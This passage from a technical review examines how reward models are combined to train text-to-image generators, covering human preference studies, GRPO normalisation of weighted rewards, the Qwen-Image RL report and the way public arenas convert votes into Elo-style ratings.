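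Eight graduate students then ranked images from four of the trained versions by visual appeal alone. The prompts came from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and attributes. An image earned 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. The last column gives the benchmark's automatic score on its complex prompts.

| Training reward | Average points from students | Benchmark score |
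|---|---|---|
| GIT alone | 0.218 | 0.405 |
| ORM or Grounding DINO alone | 1.775 | 0.396 or 0.387 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 1.942 | 0.401 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and GIT | 2.063 | 0.399 |

The second row is ambiguous because the paper's results table credits the score to ORM, while its description of the study lists the object detector.

The version trained on GIT alone had the highest benchmark score of the four, but it received so few points from students that they must have ranked it last at least 78% of the time. It also scored higher than the three-reward version on colour, shape and texture. A developer who relied on the benchmark could have chosen the version that people found least attractive.

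Jiang and colleagues suggest that mixing rewards stops the generator from overfitting to any one of them. However, both mixtures contained HPS, the only reward in the experiment trained on human preferences, and the human study did not include a version trained on HPS alone. The students who ranked images by appeal may have liked what HPS contributed rather than the effect of mixing itself. Adding the third reward improved the average rank by only about an eighth of a place.

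When Jiang and colleagues added ORM as a fourth reward, all six benchmark scores fell below those of the three-reward version. They did not show the students images from the four-reward version.

Lee and colleagues devised their estimated win rates for CaPO, a training method. The original generator made 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts, and three models scored them: MPS for general preference, VQAScore for prompt match, and VILA for aesthetics.

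CaPO converts the scores to win rates, then forms training pairs by taking the better image from the upper Pareto frontier and the worse image from the lower one. Suppose image A has win rates of 0.9 for looks and 0.3 for prompt match, B has 0.6 and 0.7, and C has 0.4 and 0.2. A and B are on the upper frontier, and both beat C on each reward. Choosing the image with the highest sum would always select B, whereas CaPO sometimes trains on A as well.

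The frontier alone gives little protection against a reward model's errors. If a defect gives an image the highest score on one reward, that image is on the frontier however badly it does on the others. CaPO limits the damage through its training target, which is the difference between the two images' average win rates:

loss = (ΔR − β · Δ log-ratio)².

ΔR is that difference. The log-ratio measures how much more likely the trained generator is to make an image than the original was, and Δ is again the difference between the two images. An image that scores high on only one reward has a modest average, so training pushes the generator towards it less strongly. But CaPO still weights the rewards, because averaging gives each one equal weight.

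In the user study, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each of 200 pairs. They preferred CaPO's images to those of the SDXL base model 54.5% of the time, to those of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 53.5% of the time, and to those of Diffusion-DPO, which trains directly on human choices from Pick-a-Pic, 52.0% of the time. These leads are small, whereas VILA, one of the training rewards, scored CaPO's images higher than SDXL's 79.2% of the time.

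The instructions asked people to choose the better-looking image, but the example of a good image also matched its prompt, so the votes reflect both appearance and prompt match. The comparison of Pareto selection with a plain sum of win rates used reward models rather than human judges. For SDXL, it showed a small advantage for Pareto selection. The VILA win rate was 79.2% with Pareto selection and 75.0% with the sum, while the MPS win rate was 61.2% with both.

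Ba and colleagues compared their optimal transport method with more of the relevant alternatives in their human study. Ten annotators saw two images at a time, in random order, and judged prompt match and visual appeal together. All the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

| Compared with the full method | Full method's win rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 76.3% |
| Trained on HP alone | 61.3% |
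| Trained on HPS alone | 74.2% |
| Four single-reward generators merged equally | 74.2% |
| Weighted sum of ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS (2:3:2:3) | 79.6% |

The fourth row is a "reward soup", which averages the trained networks' parameters instead of adding their rewards.

These percentages have wide margins of error, about ten points or a little less if each is based on 93 judgements. The study used 300 prompts, but every percentage matches a whole number out of 93 (61.3% is 57 out of 93, for example).

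Even so, the gap between 61% and 80% is probably too large to be chance. It suggests that people would have preferred the generator trained on HP alone to the one trained on the four-reward sum, although nobody compared the two directly. The generator trained on the sum did about as badly against the full method as the untrained generator did. Training on a poorly balanced sum of rewards can therefore give worse results than training on the best of those rewards alone.

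The full method ended up with only two rewards. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared new images with examples of the damage each reward typically causes. At step 200 it found oversaturation and vertical stripes, removed HPS and returned to the version saved at step 100. At step 600 it found pixelated textures, removed CLIP and returned to the version saved at step 500. From step 800, training continued with ICT and HP alone, and each image was moved towards others in the batch that scored higher on these rewards.

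This procedure in effect sets a reward's weight to zero once that reward starts doing harm. On 200 images labelled by human experts, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the experts' labels 90.5% of the time. The human study can't separate the benefit of removing rewards from that of optimal transport, because the full method uses both.

### Mixtures judged by other models

Hong and colleagues did train Janus-Pro on HPS alone as well as on mixtures, but they used GPT-4o as the judge. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a mixture of HPS and Grounding DINO had higher ratings for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics than either reward alone or the original generator. The T2I-R1 mixture also had higher ratings than HPS alone on all three. In the 1-billion-parameter version, both mixtures had lower aesthetic ratings than HPS alone. These comparisons partly fill the gap in the students' ranking,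 though GPT-4o's ratings are weaker evidence about what people like.

Hong and colleagues also added ArtifactReward, their defect detector, to five reward settings at both model sizes. Realism rose in all ten cases, but aesthetic ratings fell in seven. They attribute the lower ratings to less exaggerated colour.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how the three ratings are weighted. The WISE benchmark gives consistency a weight of 0.7, realism 0.2 and aesthetics 0.1. The last column uses weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 instead.

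| Generator and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | WISE weights | Weights favouring aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 | 0.485 |
| 1 billion, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 | 0.479 |
| 7 billion, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 0.546 |
| 7 billion, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 | 0.551 |

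For the small generator, the mixture scores higher under the benchmark's weights, and HPS alone scores higher under the other weights. If realism keeps its weight of 0.2, HPS alone moves ahead once the weight on aesthetics exceeds about 0.41. For the larger generator, the mixture scores higher in both columns, and HPS alone would move ahead only if the weight on aesthetics exceeded 0.55.

Which set of weights is better depends on what the images are for. A company that makes product photographs might care most about realism, while an app for posters might care more about striking colour. Nobody asked people which of these images they preferred, so there are no human judgements to help choose between the weights. The realism ratings may favour ArtifactReward somewhat, because one vision-language model supplied the reward for avoiding unrealistic defects and another judged how realistic the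 images looked.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. They used each of nine reward models to pick the best and worst of several candidate images, and trained the generator to produce images like the best ones more often. They also trained it using a simple ensemble of the reward models. GPT-4 scored the results on the BrushBench and EditBench benchmarks.

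| Training reward | BrushNet on BrushBench | BrushNet on EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill on EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble never had the highest score, as PickScore beat it for BrushNet and HPSv2 beat it for FLUX.1 Fill. With the ensemble, though, a developer doesn't have to know in advance which single reward suits the generator. HPSv2 was a poor choice for BrushNet, where the ensemble came second.

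Yuan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the rewards' biases. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, intricate and vividly coloured pictures, and PickScore tends to do the opposite. BrushNet already makes vivid images, so PickScore tones them down, while HPSv2 makes the plainer output of FLUX.1 Fill more vivid. Opposite biases can partly cancel in an ensemble, but a bias that most of the reward models share would remain. Yuan and colleagues found that their simple ensemble still led to some reward hacking, and report that calibrating the rewards against each other reduced it further.

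### How much the exact weights matter

GRPO normalises the total reward, so scaling all the weights equally doesn't affect training, but changing their ratio can. Suppose image A scores 3 for looks and 1 for prompt match, and image B scores 1 and 2. With weights of 1 and 1, the totals are 4 and 3, and the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B. Weights of 10 and 10 give totals of 40 and 30 but the same advantages. With weights of 1 and 3, the totals are 6 and 7, so training favours B.

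Because GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward, a reward's influence can also change from one group of images to the next. For example, four images might have HPS scores of 0.27, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.29, to which an object detector adds 1 when the requested object is present and 0 when it is missing.

| Detector scores | Advantages from the plain sum | Advantages when each reward is normalised first |
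|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.56, 0.59, 0.59, −1.73 | −0.84, 0.58, 0.58, −0.32 |

When the detector gives every image in a group the same score, the advantages depend only on HPS, however small its average effective weight, but they depend almost entirely on the detector when one image lacks the object. Ties across a whole group may explain why Hong and colleagues still saw oversaturated colours after adding Grounding DINO to HPS. In their test of clean and defective images, the detector gave both images the same score in most pairs.

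The last column normalises each reward within the group before adding them, as GDPO does:

A_i = w₁ · A_i(reward 1) + w₂ · A_i(reward 2).

Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results preserves a distinction that GRPO loses when it normalises only the total. If one of two images satisfies no requirements, GRPO gives the better image an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the better image satisfies one requirement or two. Normalising separately gives +1 and −1 when the better image satisfies one requirement, but +2 and −2 when it satisfies two.

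In the bottom row of the table, the image without the requested object now has a higher advantage than an image that contains it, because the missing object counts no more than a gap of 0.02 in HPS. Separate normalisation makes weights easier to interpret, but equal weights can still reflect the wrong priorities.

In *GDB-Reward*, Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026) conclude that careful tuning is mostly unnecessary. They trained a language model to turn a graphic design specification into a prompt for an unchanged FLUX.1-dev. The reward combined nine automatic measures in three groups: perceptual quality, accurate text and colour, and the right number of elements. One run gave the three groups equal weight, and another put 90% of the weight on text, colour and element counts.

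The equally weighted run had a composite score of 0.530, compared with 0.508 for the second run. The composite also weights the groups equally, which favours the first run, so the individual measures are better evidence. The second run was worse on three of the four measures it weighted more heavily. Text accuracy, for example, fell from 0.709 to 0.648 although its share of the weight nearly doubled.

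Deganutti and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which they say already rescales each measure by its own variance. But their formula normalises only the combined reward, so the ratio between the weights still affects training. Chance is another plausible explanation, because the runs used a single random seed and apparently only 50 training designs. The measures may also conflict little with each other, since a clearer prompt can improve the text, colours and layout together.

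Weights mattered much more in an experiment where the rewards did conflict. In *From Competition to Synergy*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to place a particular subject, such as someone's cat, in a new scene. One reward measured how closely the subject matched a reference photograph, and HPSv3 was used to reward following the prompt. They normalised each reward separately. With equal weights, the generator learned to copy the subject, but its images followed the prompt less and less. Raising the weight of the prompt reward by 50% prevented this, but the generator then learned the subject poorly.

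Huang and colleagues concluded that no fixed ratio between the prompt and subject rewards suits the whole denoising process. Early steps settle the layout and later ones add detail, so their method gives the prompt reward more weight early and the subject reward more later. It also adds a bonus when an image is above average on both rewards and lowers the advantage when the two conflict. The evidence for the two failures comes from automatic scores and sample images.

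Some comparisons of weights include no balanced mixture. Ba and colleagues tried four sets of weights, with HP's weight ranging from two thirds to four times that of HPS. But among images for the same prompt, HPS scores varied 11 to 14 times as much as HP scores, so even at its largest weight, HP had a much smaller effective weight than HPS.

The trained generators reflect this imbalance. Under all four sets of weights, HPS scored the trained generator's image above the untrained generator's 80% to 86% of the time, while HP did so only 52% to 57% of the time. When HP was the only reward used in training, its figure rose to 90%. These runs used gradients, so a reward's spread is only a rough guide to its influence. Even so, the human judges' low opinion of the weighted sum is good evidence against that mixture but only weak evidence against weighted sums in general.

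### What a sound human study needs

The choice of generators to compare matters as much as the number of votes. To test whether mixing rewards helps, a study should include the untrained generator, a version trained on each reward alone, the mixture with equal effective weights, and the mixture with tuned weights. All trained versions should start from the same generator and use the same amount of computation. Without the single-reward versions, one can't tell whether people like the effect of the mixture or of just one reward in it.

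Before they see the votes, researchers should also choose which saved version of each generator to test, using prompts that are not in the human evaluation. Lee and colleagues chose a version by its reward-model scores on prompts from Parti, a public collection that also supplied prompts for their study of SDXL.

Raters should see pairs of images without knowing which generator made which. The left-right order should be random, and the study should include every sampled prompt, because hand-picked examples can make any method look good. Showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped reveals raters who choose by position or at random.

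Appeal and prompt match need separate questions, because a single question leaves each rater to decide how much each one counts. A good order is to show the two images without the prompt and ask which looks better, then show the prompt and ask which image follows it more closely. A third question about visible defects would show whether the more attractive image also has flaws, such as a duplicated limb. With separate answers, developers can see which qualities a mixture of rewards improved or worsened, and readers can apply their own priorities.

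Each question should allow a tie, because otherwise raters have to guess when two images seem equal, which adds noise. Suppose raters call 80% of pairs equal, prefer the mixture in 15% and prefer the single reward in 5%. The mixture's win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 75% if ties are excluded. Both figures are correct, but readers need the share of ties to see that most users would notice no difference.

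The number of prompts usually matters more than the number of raters per prompt, because votes on the same pair tend to agree. If two raters agree on a share a of pairs and the overall result is close to even, the correlation between their votes is ρ = 2a − 1. With m raters per pair, n votes then carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes. CaPO's user study had 1,000 votes for each comparison, with five raters per pair. If its raters agreed 65% of the time, as ImageReward's annotators did, ρ is 0.3 and the votes are worth about 455 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 4.6 points, so even the 54.5% win rate over SDXL is barely distinguishable from an even split.

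With the same level of agreement, 600 pairs and three raters per pair would reduce the margin to about 3 points, enough to detect a 55% win rate in most cases. Three raters per pair, unlike one, also make it possible to measure agreement.

Researchers should report agreement between raters separately for each question, because low agreement can have different causes. Raters may disagree about an image's appeal because their tastes differ, and more detailed instructions could hide those differences. They should nearly always agree about whether a hand has six fingers, so low agreement on that question suggests careless raters, unclear instructions or images too small to inspect.

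## What developers and public leaderboards report

Companies that release image generators seldom publish human studies with all these comparisons. They usually describe their rewards in general terms and cite a rating from a public leaderboard. These ratings can draw on hundreds of thousands of votes, but they compare finished products, so they rarely show which part of the training helped.

### How the Qwen team combined three rewards

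The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how the Qwen team at Alibaba combined three rewards to train its text-to-image generator. Each reward came from a fine-tuned vision-language model.

The prompt-match reward first checks an image for the right objects and numbers, then attributes such as colour, then positions, and finally actions and poses. An image that fails the most important checks gets a low score however well it does on the others. The aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting and texture, and the portrait reward covers realistic skin and hair, correct anatomy and facial attractiveness. The Qwen team rewards attractive faces on purpose, although Mannering and colleagues treat a preference for them as a bias.

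These reward models learned from ratings of single images instead of preference pairs. Each assigns probabilities to the scores 1 to 5 and outputs the weighted average, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 gives 4.4. The team also trained a reward model on pairs and used both kinds to train the generator. In the published examples, training on ratings gave better texture and fewer artefacts. The team attributes this to the fact that a rating records how good an image is, while a preference pair records only which of two images is better.

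That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which discards the absolute level of each score. Ratings could still help by ranking the images more accurately. The annotators' instructions also differed. Those who rated images looked specifically for signs of AI generation, while those who compared pairs applied their criteria in a strict order, starting with how well the image matched the prompt.

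The team standardises each reward within the group of images for a prompt, as GDPO does, and then adds the weighted results. The three weights add up to 1 and depend on the prompt's category, such as portrait, landscape or typography. The portrait reward gets more weight for portrait prompts, and prompt match gets more for typography prompts.

Suppose an image is one standard deviation below average on prompt match, average on aesthetics and one standard deviation above average on the portrait reward. With invented weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, in that order, for a portrait prompt, its advantage is +0.2, so training reinforces it. With invented weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a typography prompt, its advantage is −0.6.

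The team calls this "per-category reward calibration" but describes no step that fits the weights to human choices. The companion *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) adds that the team adjusted the weights during training to avoid over-optimising any one quality. The report also describes an automated system that collects failures from tests and user feedback, and changes the rewards when it attributes a failure to reinforcement learning. User feedback may therefore influence the weights, but neither report explains how.

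### Which prompts and steps to train on

Before training, the team had the original generator make a group of images for each candidate prompt and computed each image's combined reward. They kept a prompt only if the gap between its highest and lowest rewards exceeded a threshold. They wanted to use computation on prompts where the generator could still improve. The filter should also limit the harm GRPO does by enlarging trivial reward gaps.

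However, a reward model's mistake can also cause a wide gap, so the filter will keep a prompt for which one defective image got a very high score. Because the team filtered the prompts before training, the scores for a prompt can still bunch together as the generator improves.

The report also describes reward hacking, which appeared within a few rounds when the team trained on all 40 denoising steps. The team then switched to a subset made up mostly of early steps, which determine an image's layout. Unlike ReFL, GRPO scores the finished image itself, so it can reinforce early steps too.

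Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by comparing the generator's predictions with and without the prompt, posed another problem. When the team left guidance out, reward scores rose steadily, but the generator gradually lost artistic styles and the likenesses of well-known celebrities. The three rewards evidently did not measure this loss. When the team used guidance in both image generation and the training objective, the images eventually collapsed. The team settled on using guidance only to generate the images.

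| Part of the method | What the Qwen team discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | The qualities scored and the rating scale | The number of images and annotators |
| Category weights | The formula and which reward gets more weight | Every weight, and how the team chose them |
| Changes during training | That the weights changed | When, by how much and in response to what |
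| Prompt filter | The rule | The threshold and the number of images per prompt |
| Denoising steps | A preference for early steps | Which steps |

The team standardises each reward within a prompt, so its weights are also effective weights. Publishing them would show directly how much each reward counted.

### What a gain of 78 points means

Training raised the generator's text-to-image Elo rating from 1115 to 1193. The usual formula converts a gap between two ratings into an expected win rate:

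win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A 78-point gap is equivalent to a win rate of 61%, so voters would prefer the earlier version's image in 39% of comparisons. The largest category gains were 93 points for 3D modelling and 91 for photorealism, each equivalent to a win rate of about 63%.

The report does not name the arena, but it is very probably Arena, formerly LMArena. The companion report gives Qwen-Image-2.0 a rating of 1168 there on 22 April 2026, which placed it ninth. In August, Arena (2026) rated Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro at 1191, almost the same as the 1193 in the RL report.

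The gain does not show whether the category weights helped, because the final generator also went through a stage in which one network learned to imitate two others, one trained to generate images and one to edit them. The natural comparison would be a version trained with the same weights for every category, but the report does not include one.

The team also tested both versions on Qwen-Image-Bench, whose automatic judge was trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 professional artists. The last column compares each gain with the gap between the lowest and highest scores among the 19 systems tested.

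| Quality | Before | After | Gain | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 | 21% |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 | 9% |
| Prompt match | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 | 9% |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 | 30% |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 | 22% |

Aesthetics and prompt match improved least, even though they had their own rewards. This may be partly because the ratings used to train the aesthetic reward also covered physical consistency and material texture, which the benchmark may count as real-world fidelity. The artists may also have judged beauty differently from the annotators whose ratings trained the reward.

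### Z-Reward's blind comparison

Jin and colleagues, from a different team at Alibaba, asked people to compare a generator before and after training on Z-Reward. They used the smaller of their two reward models and sent its gradient back through the generator, as ReFL does, but also into earlier denoising steps. Over 10,000 rounds, the scores for prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility all rose. Realism and aesthetics rose fastest at first.

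Professional annotators then compared images for 400 prompts without knowing which version had made them, and marked the trained version's image as better, about the same or worse. The result was

(better − worse) / (better + same + worse) = 41.3%.

If each tie counts as half a win, this is a win rate of 70.7%, but the published figure does not show how often people saw a difference. With no ties, the trained version would have been better for 71% of prompts and worse for 29%. With 40% ties, it would have been better for 51% and worse for 9%.

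If each prompt received one judgement, the margin of error is at most about 9 points, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. Here the reward and people's opinion of the images rose together, whereas in Wang and colleagues' text experiment the reward kept rising while people's opinion fell. This difference has two possible explanations, which have not been tested separately. A reward that covers four qualities leaves a generator fewer ways to raise its score by making something else worse. Jin and colleagues' rating scale also has a top score of 5, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can keep widening the gap between two images' scores.

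The study compares only the start of training with one later version, so people might have liked an intermediate version even more. Jin and colleagues tracked the rewards on the same 400 prompts, and if they used those scores to choose which version to show people, the result may be slightly too favourable. They also do not state how they combined the four scores into one reward, so the experiment does not show how to set the weights.

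### How an arena turns votes into ratings

According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can enter as many prompts and cast as many votes as they like. Arena reveals the generators' names after each vote, and only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to all of these votes, finding the ratings that make the recorded choices most probable.

Most reward models use this formula with a different unit, so a gap of 1 in a Bradley-Terry score corresponds to about 174 rating points. Arena ratings therefore share some limits of reward scores. They have no natural zero, and they reflect how many people prefer an image but not how strongly.

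The model also predicts results for pairs of generators that voters have rarely or never compared. If A beats B in 61% of votes and B beats C in 61%, the gaps add up to 156 points, so the model predicts that A will beat C in 71%. The prediction can fail when generators have different strengths. If A is best at portraits and C at lettering, for example, the result depends on what people ask for.

Arena introduced seven overlapping categories after analysing more than 4 million prompts. About 43% of prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic images, and about 10% ask for 3D work. An overall rating therefore also weights each category by how often visitors ask for it. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. The portrait ranking is more relevant to a company whose customers mostly want portraits.

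Arena also removed about 15% of prompts as noise, including requests for a written résumé or a video. Strong generators then rose and weak ones fell, which is expected if people vote almost at random on such prompts. If a generator wins 61% of comparisons on valid prompts and 50% on noisy ones, and the noisy ones make up 15% of the total, its overall win rate is 59.4%. Its 78-point lead would then appear as 66 points.

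Developers can test several unreleased versions on Arena under code names before deciding which to publish. Choosing by rating favours better versions, but also those that received lucky votes. If a developer tests five equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 9 points, the highest rating will be about 5 points too high on average. This error persists only if the published rating includes the votes used to choose the version. Repeated testing also lets a developer adapt its generator to the taste of Arena's voters, and more votes would not correct for that. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks.

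### Where the leaderboards stand

OpenAI's generators lead both Arena and Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, another ranking based on blind votes. The table gives ratings from Arena's art ranking of 29 November (Arena, 2026), its text-to-image ranking of 21 November, and an Artificial Analysis list that includes releases up to September.

| Generator | Arena, art (29 November) | Arena (21 November) | Artificial Analysis |
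|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1,422 | 1,413 | 1,195 |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst | 1,418 | 1,414 | – |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 1,391 | 1,384 | 1,189 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,333 | 1,325 | 1,148 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1,331 | 1,296 | 1,153 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 1,258 | 1,242 | 1,079 |
| Muse Image | 1,253 | 1,236 | 1,112 |

The two organisations rank these generators in a similar order but disagree about the size of the gaps between them. The art ratings imply that Sunburst beats Muse Image in 73% of votes, while Artificial Analysis's ratings imply 62%. The prompts differ, and the generators may have run at different quality settings.

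Arena's art page puts the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, at 86% of the leader's score. This percentage has no useful meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would reduce it to about 53% without changing any predicted win rate. The gap of roughly 200 points is more informative, since it implies that the leader wins about 76% of votes between the two.

Ratings from different dates can mislead in the same way. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1339. A later Artificial Analysis list rates it at 1171, on a scale that fixes another generator, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000. Because the later ratings are set relative to FLUX.2 [dev], the drop does not mean that GPT Image 2's images got worse.

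Developers often present a leaderboard result as their main evidence. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous model, almost the same as the Qwen team's gain. Companies' own studies can disagree with public leaderboards. The human evaluation in *Wan-Image* (2026) places Alibaba's generator above GPT Image 1.5 and Seedream 5.0 Lite overall. On Artificial Analysis, Wan 2.7 Pro has a rating of 983, below Seedream 5.0 Lite at 1009 and GPT Image 1.5 at 1105. The 122-point gap between Wan 2.7 Pro and GPT Image 1.5 implies that GPT Image 1.5 would win 67% of votes between the two. Alibaba's study also covered image editing, so both results could be correct.

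### Krea's objection to aesthetic filters

Some developers doubt that one standard of beauty should guide training. Lee (2026), in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, argues that filtering training images by aesthetic score builds in hidden biases. For example, a filter may reject a blurred photograph even though the photographer used blur to convey motion. Krea, a company that makes creative tools, therefore kept unattractive images in its pre-training data if their captions described them accurately. Lee argues that a generator is easier to steer away from undesirable images if it has learned what they look like.

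Lee also argues that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks. This suits routine production but not people who want to explore different styles. A generator trained towards average taste may also please nobody. If half of users want muted colours and half want vivid ones, it may produce something in between that neither group would choose.

Krea argues against aesthetic filters using reasoning and examples, but not a comparison of generators trained with and without them. Other work gives its argument some support. HPSv3 scored clean generated images well above photographs with intentional blur, and Taylor and colleagues found that the LAION predictor strongly favours realistic pictures. Krea still uses learned preferences, since Krea 2's training includes preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

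Public votes neither confirm nor refute the objection. The Qwen team did use an aesthetic filter on its higher-resolution training images. Artificial Analysis rates Qwen Image 2.0 Pro at 1029 and Krea 2 Large at 1026, a difference well within the margin of error. FLUX.1 Krea [dev], a 2025 variant of FLUX.1-dev made with Krea, is rated 844, and the original is rated 841. These generators differ in much more than their filters or their style. Two generators could also get equal ratings because some people strongly prefer one look and others strongly prefer the other.

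### What a quick vote can miss

Votes between single images cannot measure variety, which Krea says it wants to offer. Each voter sees one image from each generator, so a generator that gives every portrait the same pose and golden light is not penalised for the repetition, although someone who makes fifty portraits would soon notice it.

Quick votes may also favour qualities that people notice at once, such as vivid colour or the attractive faces that shifted the ratings in Mannering and colleagues' simulated leaderboard. An extra finger or a misspelt word in small lettering takes longer to find. Someone choosing a picture for a book cover would probably enlarge it, compare it with several others and consider whether it suits the book, but arena voters aren't given a purpose to judge by.

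It is unclear how much this changes the rankings. A study could show people the same pairs twice, once for a few seconds and once with time to enlarge and inspect both images. If the ratings hardly changed, quick votes would be an adequate substitute for slower judgement.

The rating formula can also take account of a visible feature such as saturation:

P(A over B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ · (x_A − x_B)).

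Here θ is a generator's rating in Bradley-Terry units, x is the saturation of its image, and γ measures how much saturation sways voters. Arena already adjusts for the style of written answers in this way, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides open code for fitting such models. For images, someone would have to decide which features to adjust for. If people choose vivid pictures because they enjoy them, removing the effect of saturation would make the ranking a worse measure of what they like.
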